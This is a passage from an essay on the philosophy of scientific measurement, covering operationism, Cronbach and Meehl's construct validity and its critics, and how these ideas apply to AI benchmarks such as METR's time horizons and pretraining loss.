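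Hempel himself advised that "concept formation and theory formation must go hand in hand". A scientist who introduces a concept is betting that it will enter laws, and she should give it up if it doesn't. On this reading, the verdict on hage is provisional.

### Bridgman's doubts about unity

Bridgman doubted that science would ever form a single, simple network. In 1929 he predicted that physicists who extended their range far enough would find nature "neither understandable nor subject to law".

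One of Bridgman's examples concerns speed. A driver can measure her speed by the milestones she passes and the clock on her dashboard. At ordinary speeds she gets the same result as someone using clocks at the roadside. But moving clocks run slow, and at 80 percent of the speed of light the dashboard clock advances only 0.6 seconds for each second at the roadside. The driver therefore measures her speed as 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, times the speed of light. On this measure, a body can reach any speed if it gets enough energy, which Bridgman found natural, but light has an infinite speed, which he found most unnatural. He concluded that "all sorts of phenomena cannot at the same time be treated simply".

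Hempel could accept two concepts of speed here, where people expected one. Physicists use both, and dashboard speed gives the simpler law, since momentum is mass times dashboard speed however fast the body moves.

Bridgman's worry about distant ranges is more serious. He pointed out that the same equations of motion cover a star entering our galaxy and an electron in an atom, although the procedures for measuring the two have nothing in common. Physicists can decide whether one concept covers such different ranges by checking whether a law from one range still holds, with the same constants, in the other.

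Newton made a check of this kind with the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the stone's rate, which is 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. Calculating the acceleration from the size of the Moon's orbit and the time it takes to go round also gives 0.0027. The same law covers both the distance to the Moon and the height of a falling stone, which Bridgman would say are different kinds of length.

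Bridgman's suspicions about the electron were justified, since it does not follow a definite path round the nucleus. Physicists learned this, however, by supposing that it did and finding that the resulting theory failed for most atoms. A physicist who had refused from the start to extend the concept of an orbit would have avoided the error, but he would not have discovered where the concept no longer applies. Even if nature is as disunited as Bridgman thought, Hempel's policy is the better way to find that out.

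### An average of three benchmarks

Suppose an evaluator averages each model's scores on three tests: benchmark W, a translation benchmark, and a test of refusing harmful requests. One model scores 90, 60 and 30 percent, and another scores 30, 60 and 90. Both average 60 percent, much as two very different people can both have a hage of 68,000.

If the three scores are unrelated, the comparison with hage is fair, because whatever the average predicts, the separate scores predict better. Many of the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared are nearly unrelated. But the plain average in Zhu's study predicted left-out scores well, so it does enter a regularity, though only a statistical one. Evaluators therefore have to check the correlations to find out whether an unweighted average is like hage.

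### Hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. Engineers make timed attempts at each of 228 software tasks, typically about four per task, and the geometric mean of the successful times counts as the task's length. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The models then attempt each task several times, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

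METR (2026) gives the formula as

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, that chance is 80 percent for a 15-minute task, 50 percent for a one-hour task and 20 percent for a four-hour task. The equation has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues use for their capability index, but the logarithm of human time replaces an estimated difficulty. People can measure human time without running any AI model, so the horizon is tied to a quantity that doesn't depend on the test results.

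The horizons have grown fast. GPT-4's was 4 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that horizons double every 7 months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 on, or roughly a tenfold increase a year. The published chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. None of the tasks takes people longer than 30 hours, which leaves little room to measure stronger models.

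The individual figures are rough, with margins of error that are often a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the tasks it had published, its estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, and Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained on the published tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that about 34 percent of the tasks in HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, have public solutions that models may have seen.

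The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice the true one, for example, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

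A more basic criticism is that the time a task takes people does not always indicate its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also cite studies in which human time predicted success poorly on video tasks and on a broad range of economic tasks. The regularity may hold for little besides software. Even for software, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand every shorter task to a model, since some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

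### Predicting the next word

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict it. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8, its loss on that word is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. If the probability is 1/4, the loss is about 1.39. The model's loss is the average over a long text. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

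In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78, and then to 1.59 with another tenfold increase. Developers use curves like this to plan large training runs from small ones, which gives loss a better claim to systematic import than an average of benchmarks.

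In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress and as a guide for safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own record, which Cotra and Denain analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which was kept out of their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the increase at between 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

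The break may have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the code sample was small.

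Loss also misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage.

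### Trends with dates in them

The yearly rates for horizons, capability indices and loss are trends that could break at any time, because progress depends on what companies build and how much they spend, not on the date. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth of horizons "entirely empirical", since METR's equation does not contain release dates, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as current ones.

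Several of these rates have changed. Epoch AI's capability index, a rescaled version of the one by Ho and colleagues, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, perhaps because recent training has not focused on its unusual conditions. Trends vary in this way when they depend on the methods each company adopts.

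The power law for loss is closer to a law because it connects loss with computing power instead of with a date. An engineer can use it to predict the loss she would get if she trained a model with ten times as much computing power and kept the method and the kind of data the same. The break in February 2026 does not refute it, since OpenAI may have changed its methods.

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, looks for a similar basis for time horizons. It treats a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed. In the simplest case, each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before. If that chance is 99 percent, a model has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If this is right, horizons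 double regularly because error rates halve regularly, but why error rates do so still needs to be explained.

A law connecting loss with capability would be even more useful, but it cannot rely on loss alone, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If capability depends mainly on loss and on how well a model uses additional output, models that match on both should get about the same capability score, regardless of who trained them or when. Nobody can yet check this across companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts.

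## Defining a construct by its place in a theory

Hempel judged a concept by the laws in which it appears. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl, who drew on his work, held that these laws also give the concept its meaning. They came to this view through the practical problem of how to check psychological tests. A committee of the American Psychological Association, chaired by Cronbach, had spent four years deciding what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test, and had found that the usual ways of checking did not apply to many tests.

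The usual ways of checking a test work when people agree on a standard to check it against. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks uses it only to predict how well they will do the job, so he can compare their scores with their later work. A teacher who wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give the same pupils both and compare the results. The later work and the dictation are called criteria. The psychologist Harold Bechtoldt pointed out in 1951 that anyone who checks a test against a criterion accepts some set of operations "as an adequate definition of whatever is to be measured".

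Often nobody accepts any criterion as adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a figure they are copying are "compulsively rigid". She checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient did not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rated him as rigid because, although he seemed easy-going, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots, so she has no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging her test.

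Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct, such as rigidity, as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of a construct. Psychologists have to investigate it whenever no single criterion defines what they want to measure.

### Six principles

Cronbach and Meehl called the interlocking laws around a construct its nomological network, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". They set out six principles, which in plain words are:

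1. To say what something is, scientifically, is to state the laws in which it occurs.
2. A law may connect two observable quantities, a construct and an observable quantity, or two constructs. It may hold without exception or only on average.
3. Scientists may use a construct only if some laws in its network concern things people can observe. The chain of reasoning from the construct to those observations can be long.
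4. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to its network or making the existing ones more definite.
5. Scientists are justified in adding a construct or a law if it leads to predictions that observation confirms, or if it lets them make the same predictions with fewer laws. When observations do not fit, they have some choice about which part of the network to change.
6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct, even if nobody can compare them directly.

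The last principle departs furthest from Bridgman, who let two procedures share a name only if they agree wherever both can be carried out. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature. Physicists speak of the temperature of the Sun and of a gas in a room, although nobody can put a gas thermometer in the Sun. They can work out the temperature of its surface from its light. The wavelength at which a hot body glows most brightly, in thousandths of a millimetre, multiplied by its temperature in kelvins, is about 2,900. Sunlight is brightest at about 0.5, so the surface is at roughly

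2,900 / 0.5 = 5,800 kelvins.

Bridgman could reply that both methods work on a furnace and agree there. But the Sun is much hotter than a furnace, and physicists rely on the theory of heat radiation, not on any overlap between the methods, when they assume that the same law holds at the Sun's temperature.

### Sweating palms

Suppose a psychologist finds that students' scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If she reports only the correlation, she has offered no interpretation, so nobody can ask for a different one. But once she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, people can reasonably ask whether it measures something else, such as academic ambition, since an ambitious student would also sweat at the news.

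Cronbach and Meehl then add some further invented findings. Scores on X correlate at

- .45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers say they are;
- .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking;
- .68 with the Taylor Anxiety Scale, an existing questionnaire.

Average scores on X also fall steadily across four groups: patients with an anxiety disorder, patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and patients with a psychopathic personality. Ambition would not explain why high scorers think less clearly under electric shock. And X has negligible correlations with social class, career aims and values. A measure of ambition should correlate at least with career aims, so Cronbach and Meehl think it fairly safe to reject the idea that X measures ambition.

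None of these measures could serve as a definition of anxiety proneness. Even the Taylor scale shares only .68², or 46 percent, of its variation with X. The support comes from the whole pattern of correlations, including those near zero. But if X is also a questionnaire, part of the .68 may come from the shared method, the problem Campbell and Fiske's matrix addresses. The evidence also rules out ambition but not every other explanation. People who are simply excitable might also seem tense, sweat at bad news and think badly under shock. To separate the two, the psychologist could tell students that they had won a prize and see whether the high scorers sweat at that too.

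A high correlation can count against a test, so psychologists need a theory of the construct to judge how high a correlation should be. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked a questionnaire about attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with other people. The questionnaire would have been suspect if the two groups had not differed, but also if it had separated them perfectly, because some people who have little liking for the church attend anyway. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence test item that correlated at .95 with age among schoolchildren.

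### Between 36 and 84 percent

Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than conclude simply that the test "is valid". An exact figure is rarely possible, but psychologists can sometimes set limits on it.

In their example, a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, which is .16. At least 16 percent of the variation in the creativity test is therefore irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84 percent can reflect it.

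For the lower limit, they use a laboratory task in which people improvise a hat rack from a few odd parts. The task is a poor measure of creativity but a relevant one. If it correlates at .60 with the test, the two share .60², or 36 percent, of their variance. Creativity then seems to account for between 36 and 84 percent of the variance in the test's scores.

Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative, because the test and the hat rack might have something other than creativity in common. This could matter a good deal. If success with the hat rack correlates at .50 with arithmetic knowledge, the part of it that is independent of arithmetic correlates with the test at only

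(.60 − .40 × .50) / √(1 − .50²) = .46,

and the lower limit drops to .46², or 21 percent. More studies would narrow the range, but a psychologist who has only these three measures knows little more than that the test has something to do with creativity.

### Careless hunters and Broadway actors

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, includes a "psychopathic deviate" scale. Psychologists developed it on hospital patients whose diagnosis was psychopathic personality of an "asocial and amoral type". Researchers later found high scores among several quite different groups:

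- Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, compared with other hunters;
- professional actors;
- high-school students whose classmates thought them the least responsible, who scored more than a standard deviation above those thought the most responsible;
- students who dropped out of high school;
- nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy" and "unafraid of mental patients".

People with low scores tended to strike others as good-natured.

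Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description of behaviour that fits both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors", and then to check whether it also fits the nurses. A tendency to shoot people by accident is too narrow a definition of the trait. "A disposition to break society's rules" covers the patients and perhaps the hunters, but most of what makes a student seem irresponsible is within the rules, and so is acting. Cronbach and Meehl think clinicians can predict all these results because they have a rough theory of the personality behind them. Someone who feels unusually little fear, for instance, might be careless with a gun, comfortable on a stage and calm on a psychiatric ward.

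An operationist can define the trait as the score on the scale and treat the rest as a list of correlations. This is consistent, but he then has no reason to expect actors to score high before anyone has tested them. How much this counts against him depends on whether the clinicians made their predictions before they knew the results. Cronbach and Meehl report that experts asked to predict the result for the hunters always named this scale, another one, or both. For most of the other groups, they say only that any clinician would have guessed the result, which is easy to believe once it is known.

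### Bechtoldt's attack

In 1959 Bechtoldt argued that psychologists should drop the notion of construct validity because it confused a concept's meaning with its usefulness. On his view, a psychologist first defines a term by stating operations, and then does research to discover which laws the concept enters. Those laws show whether the concept is worth having, but they are not part of its meaning. If they were, every discovery about anxiety would change the meaning of "anxiety", and nobody could tell the definitions from the discoveries.

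Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted part of this. They wrote that altering the network to fit new results is "in effect, redefining the construct", and that anyone who does so must test the new version on fresh data before publishing it. Bechtoldt was right that this makes definition harder to distinguish from discovery. But an operationist can keep the two distinct only by using one procedure for each term. If he uses two, as with the silver and the needle, his definitions together imply a factual claim.

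He also needs some way to use tests without constructs. Two other psychologists, Spiker and McCandless, had proposed listing what each test predicts and applying an old test's list to any new test that predicts its scores. Cronbach and Meehl objected that this is safe only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither measures anything the other doesn't. Their standard is stricter than it sounds, because two tests can correlate highly and still predict different things. If the tests correlate at .90, which most psychologists would consider excellent, and the old test correlates at .50 with college grades, the new test's correlation with grades can still be anywhere from .07 to .83.

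A list is also little help with situations that nobody has studied. A counsellor may have to predict how a client will cope with something no research participant has faced. She might reason from the most similar situation on the list, but to judge which one is most similar, she needs some idea of what the test measures.

### How much theory is enough?

If laws give a construct its meaning, a construct with few known laws has a vague meaning. Cronbach and Meehl admitted this, writing that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is when they know all the laws involving it, but that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is".

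When a construct is vaguely defined, psychologists can disagree about whether a test measures it. One psychologist may use "aggressiveness" for open attacks on other people, while another includes hostility that people repress. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required anyone who claims construct validity to state the theory explicitly enough for others to accept or reject it.

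The psychometrician Denny Borsboom doubts that psychology has theories of this kind. His dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), describes psychology's networks as "nomological sketchwork", too vague to exclude rival interpretations. In the case of Test X, for example, if the network gives "anxiety proneness" its whole meaning, and everything in the network is equally true of excitability, then there is no fact about which of the two the term refers to.

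Cronbach and Meehl can answer that psychologists should add more laws, such as one about how anxious people react to winning prizes. A loose meaning can become more definite as research continues. They noted in 1955 that the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino. This is a reasonable account of how concepts develop, but their remark about knowing *all* the laws is too strict, because by that standard nobody knows what temperature is either. Some laws must matter more to a construct's meaning than others, and the six principles give no way to tell which.

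### Does the attribute have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition does not refer to a network, correlations or anyone's evidence.

Borsboom's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the argument, separates validity from validation. Validation is the research people do to find out whether a test has validity, much as a trial is held to find out whether someone is guilty. He thinks most writers on the subject have described validation and called it validity. It also follows, on his view, that validity does not come in degrees. The figures of 36 and 84 percent would concern how well the test measures creativity, which he treats as a separate question.

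An example from Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, helps show why causes matter. Cities with more churches have more murders, because bigger cities have more of both. If someone used the number of churches to measure lawlessness, it would correlate with murders, burglaries and the number of police officers, just as a theory of lawlessness predicts. But lawlessness does not cause churches to be built. Cronbach and Meehl would tell this person to look for correlations that ought to be near zero. Lawlessness should have nothing to do with the number of dentists, yet that number also rises with the number of churches. This correlation would expose the mistake if someone thought to check it. Borsboom's point is that the number of churches is a bad measure of lawlessness even if no one checks.

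His definition has its own difficulty, which is that it makes a test valid for everything that affects its scores. Pupils who have slept badly do worse in algebra exams. Sleep exists, and differences in sleep cause differences in the scores, so an algebra exam would be a valid test of how well pupils slept. Borsboom could avoid this by requiring that nothing else affect the scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) describes a statistical model that comes close to this requirement, in which scores depend on one unobserved attribute and, once that is fixed, on no other variable. But Borsboom concedes in his dissertation that this is not a realistic assumption about psychological tests. Hardly any test would therefore be valid if he added the requirement.

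The causal account still explains better than the network does what people are claiming when they say that a test measures anxiety. It gives them no help in finding out whether the claim is true, and Borsboom agrees that such claims are hard to prove or refute. For that they need evidence of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl described. (Haig (2023), in *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, would replace networks with theories that scientists judge by how well they explain things.)

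### Interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick built on this idea in 1989, defining validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". Michael Kane later developed this into a method in which whoever uses a test sets out the argument that leads from the score to a decision, and then checks each step.

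Suppose a school uses an arithmetic test to choose pupils for extra lessons. The school might argue that a pupil with a low score would also do badly on similar questions, that pupils who do badly on such questions are weak at arithmetic in class, and that pupils who are weak in class benefit from extra lessons. The last claim could be false even if the test measures arithmetic perfectly, and then the school should not use the test in this way.

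In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and colleagues object that applying the word "valid" to interpretations of test scores instead of to tests adds nothing. To call the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid is only to call it true, so "valid" may as well go back to describing tests. They are right about that interpretation, but giving extra lessons to low scorers is neither true nor false, and a school still has to decide whether to do it. At the end of the paper, they concede to Messick that norms and values play a part, because the truth of "IQ scores measure intelligence" depends on which theory of measurement one adopts, and neither logic nor evidence settles that choice. Borsboom says in his dissertation that he no longer accepts that conclusion.

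Messick and Kane explain how to defend a decision, but they say less about what a construct is. A school that wants to know whether its test measures arithmetic or reading needs a theory of both before it can begin the kind of argument Kane describes.

### A programme few people carried out

Psychologists have cited the 1955 paper for decades, but according to Schimmack, few have done what it recommended. Articles often state that a measure "has construct validity" as if this were a yes-or-no matter, and often the only evidence is that the measure gives consistent results. Measurements of hair length are consistent too, but they do not measure intelligence. He reports that where researchers have used several methods, only about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in rating-scale scores turns out to be valid.

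He says that psychologists need at least three independent methods to work out how much of the variation in a measure a trait accounts for. If two raters' judgments correlate at .40, and they agree only because both respond to the same trait, the trait might account for 40 percent of the variation in each set of ratings. It might also account for 64 percent in one and 25 percent in the other, since √.64 × √.25 is also .40. Correlating both sets with a third rater's judgments makes it possible to work out the percentage for each.

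Schimmack reproduces ratings of how well children listen, from a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers' ratings correlate at .558 with fathers' and at .450 with teachers', and fathers' correlate at .436 with teachers'. For mothers, the valid share would be

.558 × .450 / .436 = .58, or 58 percent.

The same calculation gives 54 percent for fathers and 35 percent for teachers. (Parents talk to each other about their children, so their figures may be too high.)

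These percentages do not show how well the ratings measure listening. The three groups also rated how organized the children were. Two different people's ratings of the same quality correlate at .42 on average, and their ratings of the two different qualities correlate almost as strongly, at .40. In Schimmack's statistical model, listening and being organized correlate at .99. The raters agree about something, but it may be a general impression of the child rather than listening.

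Kane replied that he would support such proposals where theory is strong enough, but that in most areas of research "the required theory is lacking". Schimmack accepts this for educational testing but not for research on attitudes, personality or well-being. The ratings of children support Schimmack to some extent, since it took little theory to find that two supposed symptoms were indistinguishable, though it would take more to say what the raters were agreeing about.

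### 445 benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to ask how their own tests compare with these standards. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out the ones that were clearly irrelevant. From the remaining 522, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each. They found that

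- 78.2 percent of the articles defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, though 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested;
- 27.0 percent chose tasks at least partly because they were easy to obtain;
- 81.3 percent scored at least some answers by exact matching, as benchmark W does;
- 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models;
- 53.4 percent gave some evidence of construct validity;
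- 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities.

The last figure covers the closest thing to a check on a network, which about two thirds of the articles did not do. The figures are approximate. Agreement between two experts reviewing the same article averaged .52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

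The first of the review's eight recommendations is to give a "precise and operational definition" of whatever a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues do not mean "operational" in Bridgman's sense, because they also ask for evidence that the benchmark measures the right thing.

They examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of school word problems much like those in W. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics but find it less clear that doing well on it shows "logical reasoning". The benchmark's designers say that the problems require reading comprehension as well as reasoning. Models also do worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they saw some of the originals in training.

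Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people go wrong on a test. They wrote that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if students fail because they misread the questions. The same applies to W. If a model gets 430 of the 500 problems right and misreads 40 of the other 70, better reading alone could raise its score from 86 to 94 percent.

### A network for reasoning

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should take up the 1955 programme. He rejects Borsboom's account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, to particular parts of a model, but nothing as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben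 finds Messick and Kane's account more usable but thinks it explains too little about what reasoning is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

Freiesleben describes four steps for building a reasoning benchmark:

1. Write down the network before making any test. It should state which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other capabilities. He expects it to go with working memory, for example, and to be independent of emotional intelligence.
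2. Make a benchmark for each task. One task is to continue a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Check that the items represent the task, that separate benchmarks for the same task agree, and that the scores predict any outcome people want to use them for.
3. Define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores. Calculate it for many models, and check whether it correlates with the other capabilities as the network predicts.
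4. If it does not, revise the benchmarks or the network. (He would usually suspect the benchmarks first.)

Under this plan, W could be at most one of the tasks. Researchers can also run the same model on hundreds of tests, which psychologists could never do with people because people get tired. Networks for models could therefore be much denser than the ones Borsboom calls sketchwork.

The data of Desai and colleagues include an example of how a prediction of this kind can succeed. A model that refuses everything would look perfect on a test of refusing harmful requests, so researchers introduced benchmarks for "over-refusal", a model's tendency to turn down harmless ones. They therefore had reason to expect a trade-off between the two scores. In the data, models that did better at refusing harmful requests did tend to do worse on over-refusal.

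For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in human psychology, which arranges abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. He acknowledges that it is a theory of people and may need changes for models. He starts there because readers will understand "reasoning" as they do when they talk about one another, so the technical term should stay close to that meaning.

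This is a good reason for choosing the word carefully, but it does not show that the laws will also hold for language models. A child working on the tank problem has to keep 240 litres, 8 litres a minute and "half empty" in mind, so poor working memory makes her reasoning worse. A language model has the whole problem in its input. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can reason very well despite very poor working memory. On his account, researchers have to resolve this conflict, and they might have to conclude that the benchmark does not measure reasoning. They might equally conclude that the human law describes a limitation of people.

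His third step has a further problem. Psychologists usually calculate such correlations across people of about the same age, whereas a leaderboard mixes small models with large ones and old with new. The large, recent models tend to be better at nearly everything, so reasoning would correlate with emotional intelligence across models even if the two were quite separate, just as the number of churches correlates with the number of murders across cities. Desai and colleagues suggest partly correcting for this in their own comparison by removing the main dimension that all the benchmarks share before examining the rest. But in the human theory, the general factor is part of the network and helps explain why reasoning correlates with working memory. Researchers who remove it would need new predictions about the remaining correlations, which the theory of human abilities may not supply.

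## Measurement that already depends on theory

Cronbach and Meehl deliberately included theory in the meaning of a construct, whereas Bridgman had wanted to keep it out. Newton's theory of time had failed, but concepts defined by operations seemed likely to survive such a failure, because measuring a length with a rod does not appear to commit anyone to a theory. Critics answer that people need theory to choose an operation, describe it and correct its results.

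Bridgman's own procedure for measuring length depends on theory. The rod has to be at its standard temperature, since metal expands when warmed. Checking the temperature with a mercury thermometer means measuring the length of the mercury column. Full instructions for measuring either quantity therefore have to refer to the other. Whoever writes the instructions also has to know that heat affects the rod's length and that the colour of the walls does not.

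### Duhem, Hanson and Putnam

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, two decades before Bridgman's book, that measurement already depends on theory. He describes a physicist in a laboratory watching a band of light move along a scale. The light reflects off a small mirror on a swinging iron bar. If a visitor asks what he is doing, he will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying a bar with a mirror on it. The visitor could memorise every movement of the physicist's hands and still not understand the answer without learning some theory of electricity.

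Duhem also described how a physicist corrects a reading. The physicist uses a real instrument but reasons about an ideal one. In an ideal pressure gauge, the mercury has the same density throughout, whereas real mercury is very slightly denser at the bottom, where the weight of the mercury above compresses it. To correct the reading, the physicist reasons about a more realistic gauge instead, and he needs theory to work out what difference that makes.

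An operationist could put the corrections into a table and make the table part of the procedure, so that a technician could follow it without knowing any physics. But whoever writes the table still needs to know physics, and if the table is part of the definition, every improvement to it creates a new concept.

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson gave the best-known version of the argument in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), where he called seeing "theory-laden". He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, sees the Sun rise. Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a Sun that stays still. Hanson's example threatens operationism less than Duhem's argument does, because the two men could still agree on how many degrees separate the Sun from the horizon at seven o'clock, and an operationist needs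 only that kind of agreement. In Duhem's laboratory, by contrast, everyone can agree about the band of light and still not know the resistance.

In *What Theories Are Not* (1962), Putnam objected to dividing scientific vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. He argued that if an observational term is one that can never apply to something unobservable, there are no observational terms. Newton applied "red" to the particles he thought made up red light, which were too small to see, and a small child can understand a story about people too little to see. Scientists also use theoretical terms to report observations, as when physicists say they observed the creation of two electron–positron pairs.

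The usual way to rescue the distinction is to make it relative, as Hempel did when he contrasted a theory's new terms with words that scientists already understood. The older words may depend on older theories, but they don't depend on the theory under test. That is often enough for a fair test, though it gives up the hope of a foundation free of all theory. (Some philosophers have stopped hoping for one. According to Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, recent work treats measurement as dependent on theory by default.)

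### Margenau's dilemma

Theory enters an operation mainly through calculation, so it matters whether calculation counts as part of the operation. Bridgman said that it did, and complained that people expected every concept in physics to get its meaning from the laboratory. Margenau objected that including calculation makes operationalism trivial, while excluding it makes operationalism too strict.

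If operational definitions can include paper-and-pencil operations, a person's "Saturn influence" has as good an operational definition as length, because any astrologer who calculates it from the date of birth by the same fixed rules will get the same number. If they can include only laboratory acts, surveyors can no longer calculate distances from angles. Strictly, nobody can even measure a house lot with a rod, because counting how many times the rod fits is a mental act.

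One compromise is to require at least one laboratory act and allow any calculation that starts from it, but an astrologer can meet this condition by reading the time of birth off a clock. Bridgman came close to this compromise in 1953, when he said that theoretical physicists could explore any "free mental construction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked only that the system as a whole connect to operations at some point, and Lindsay pointed out that Einstein had said the same.

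Bridgman continued to prefer instruments without giving a convincing reason, and he admitted that he had never analysed what makes an operation suitable. This was a particular problem for psychologists, many of whom had adopted operationism to exclude people's reports of their own mental states. Their experiments consist largely of spoken instructions and answers, so they had to accept verbal operations as legitimate, and they then had no clear ground for rejecting those reports.

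### Is an atom a clock?

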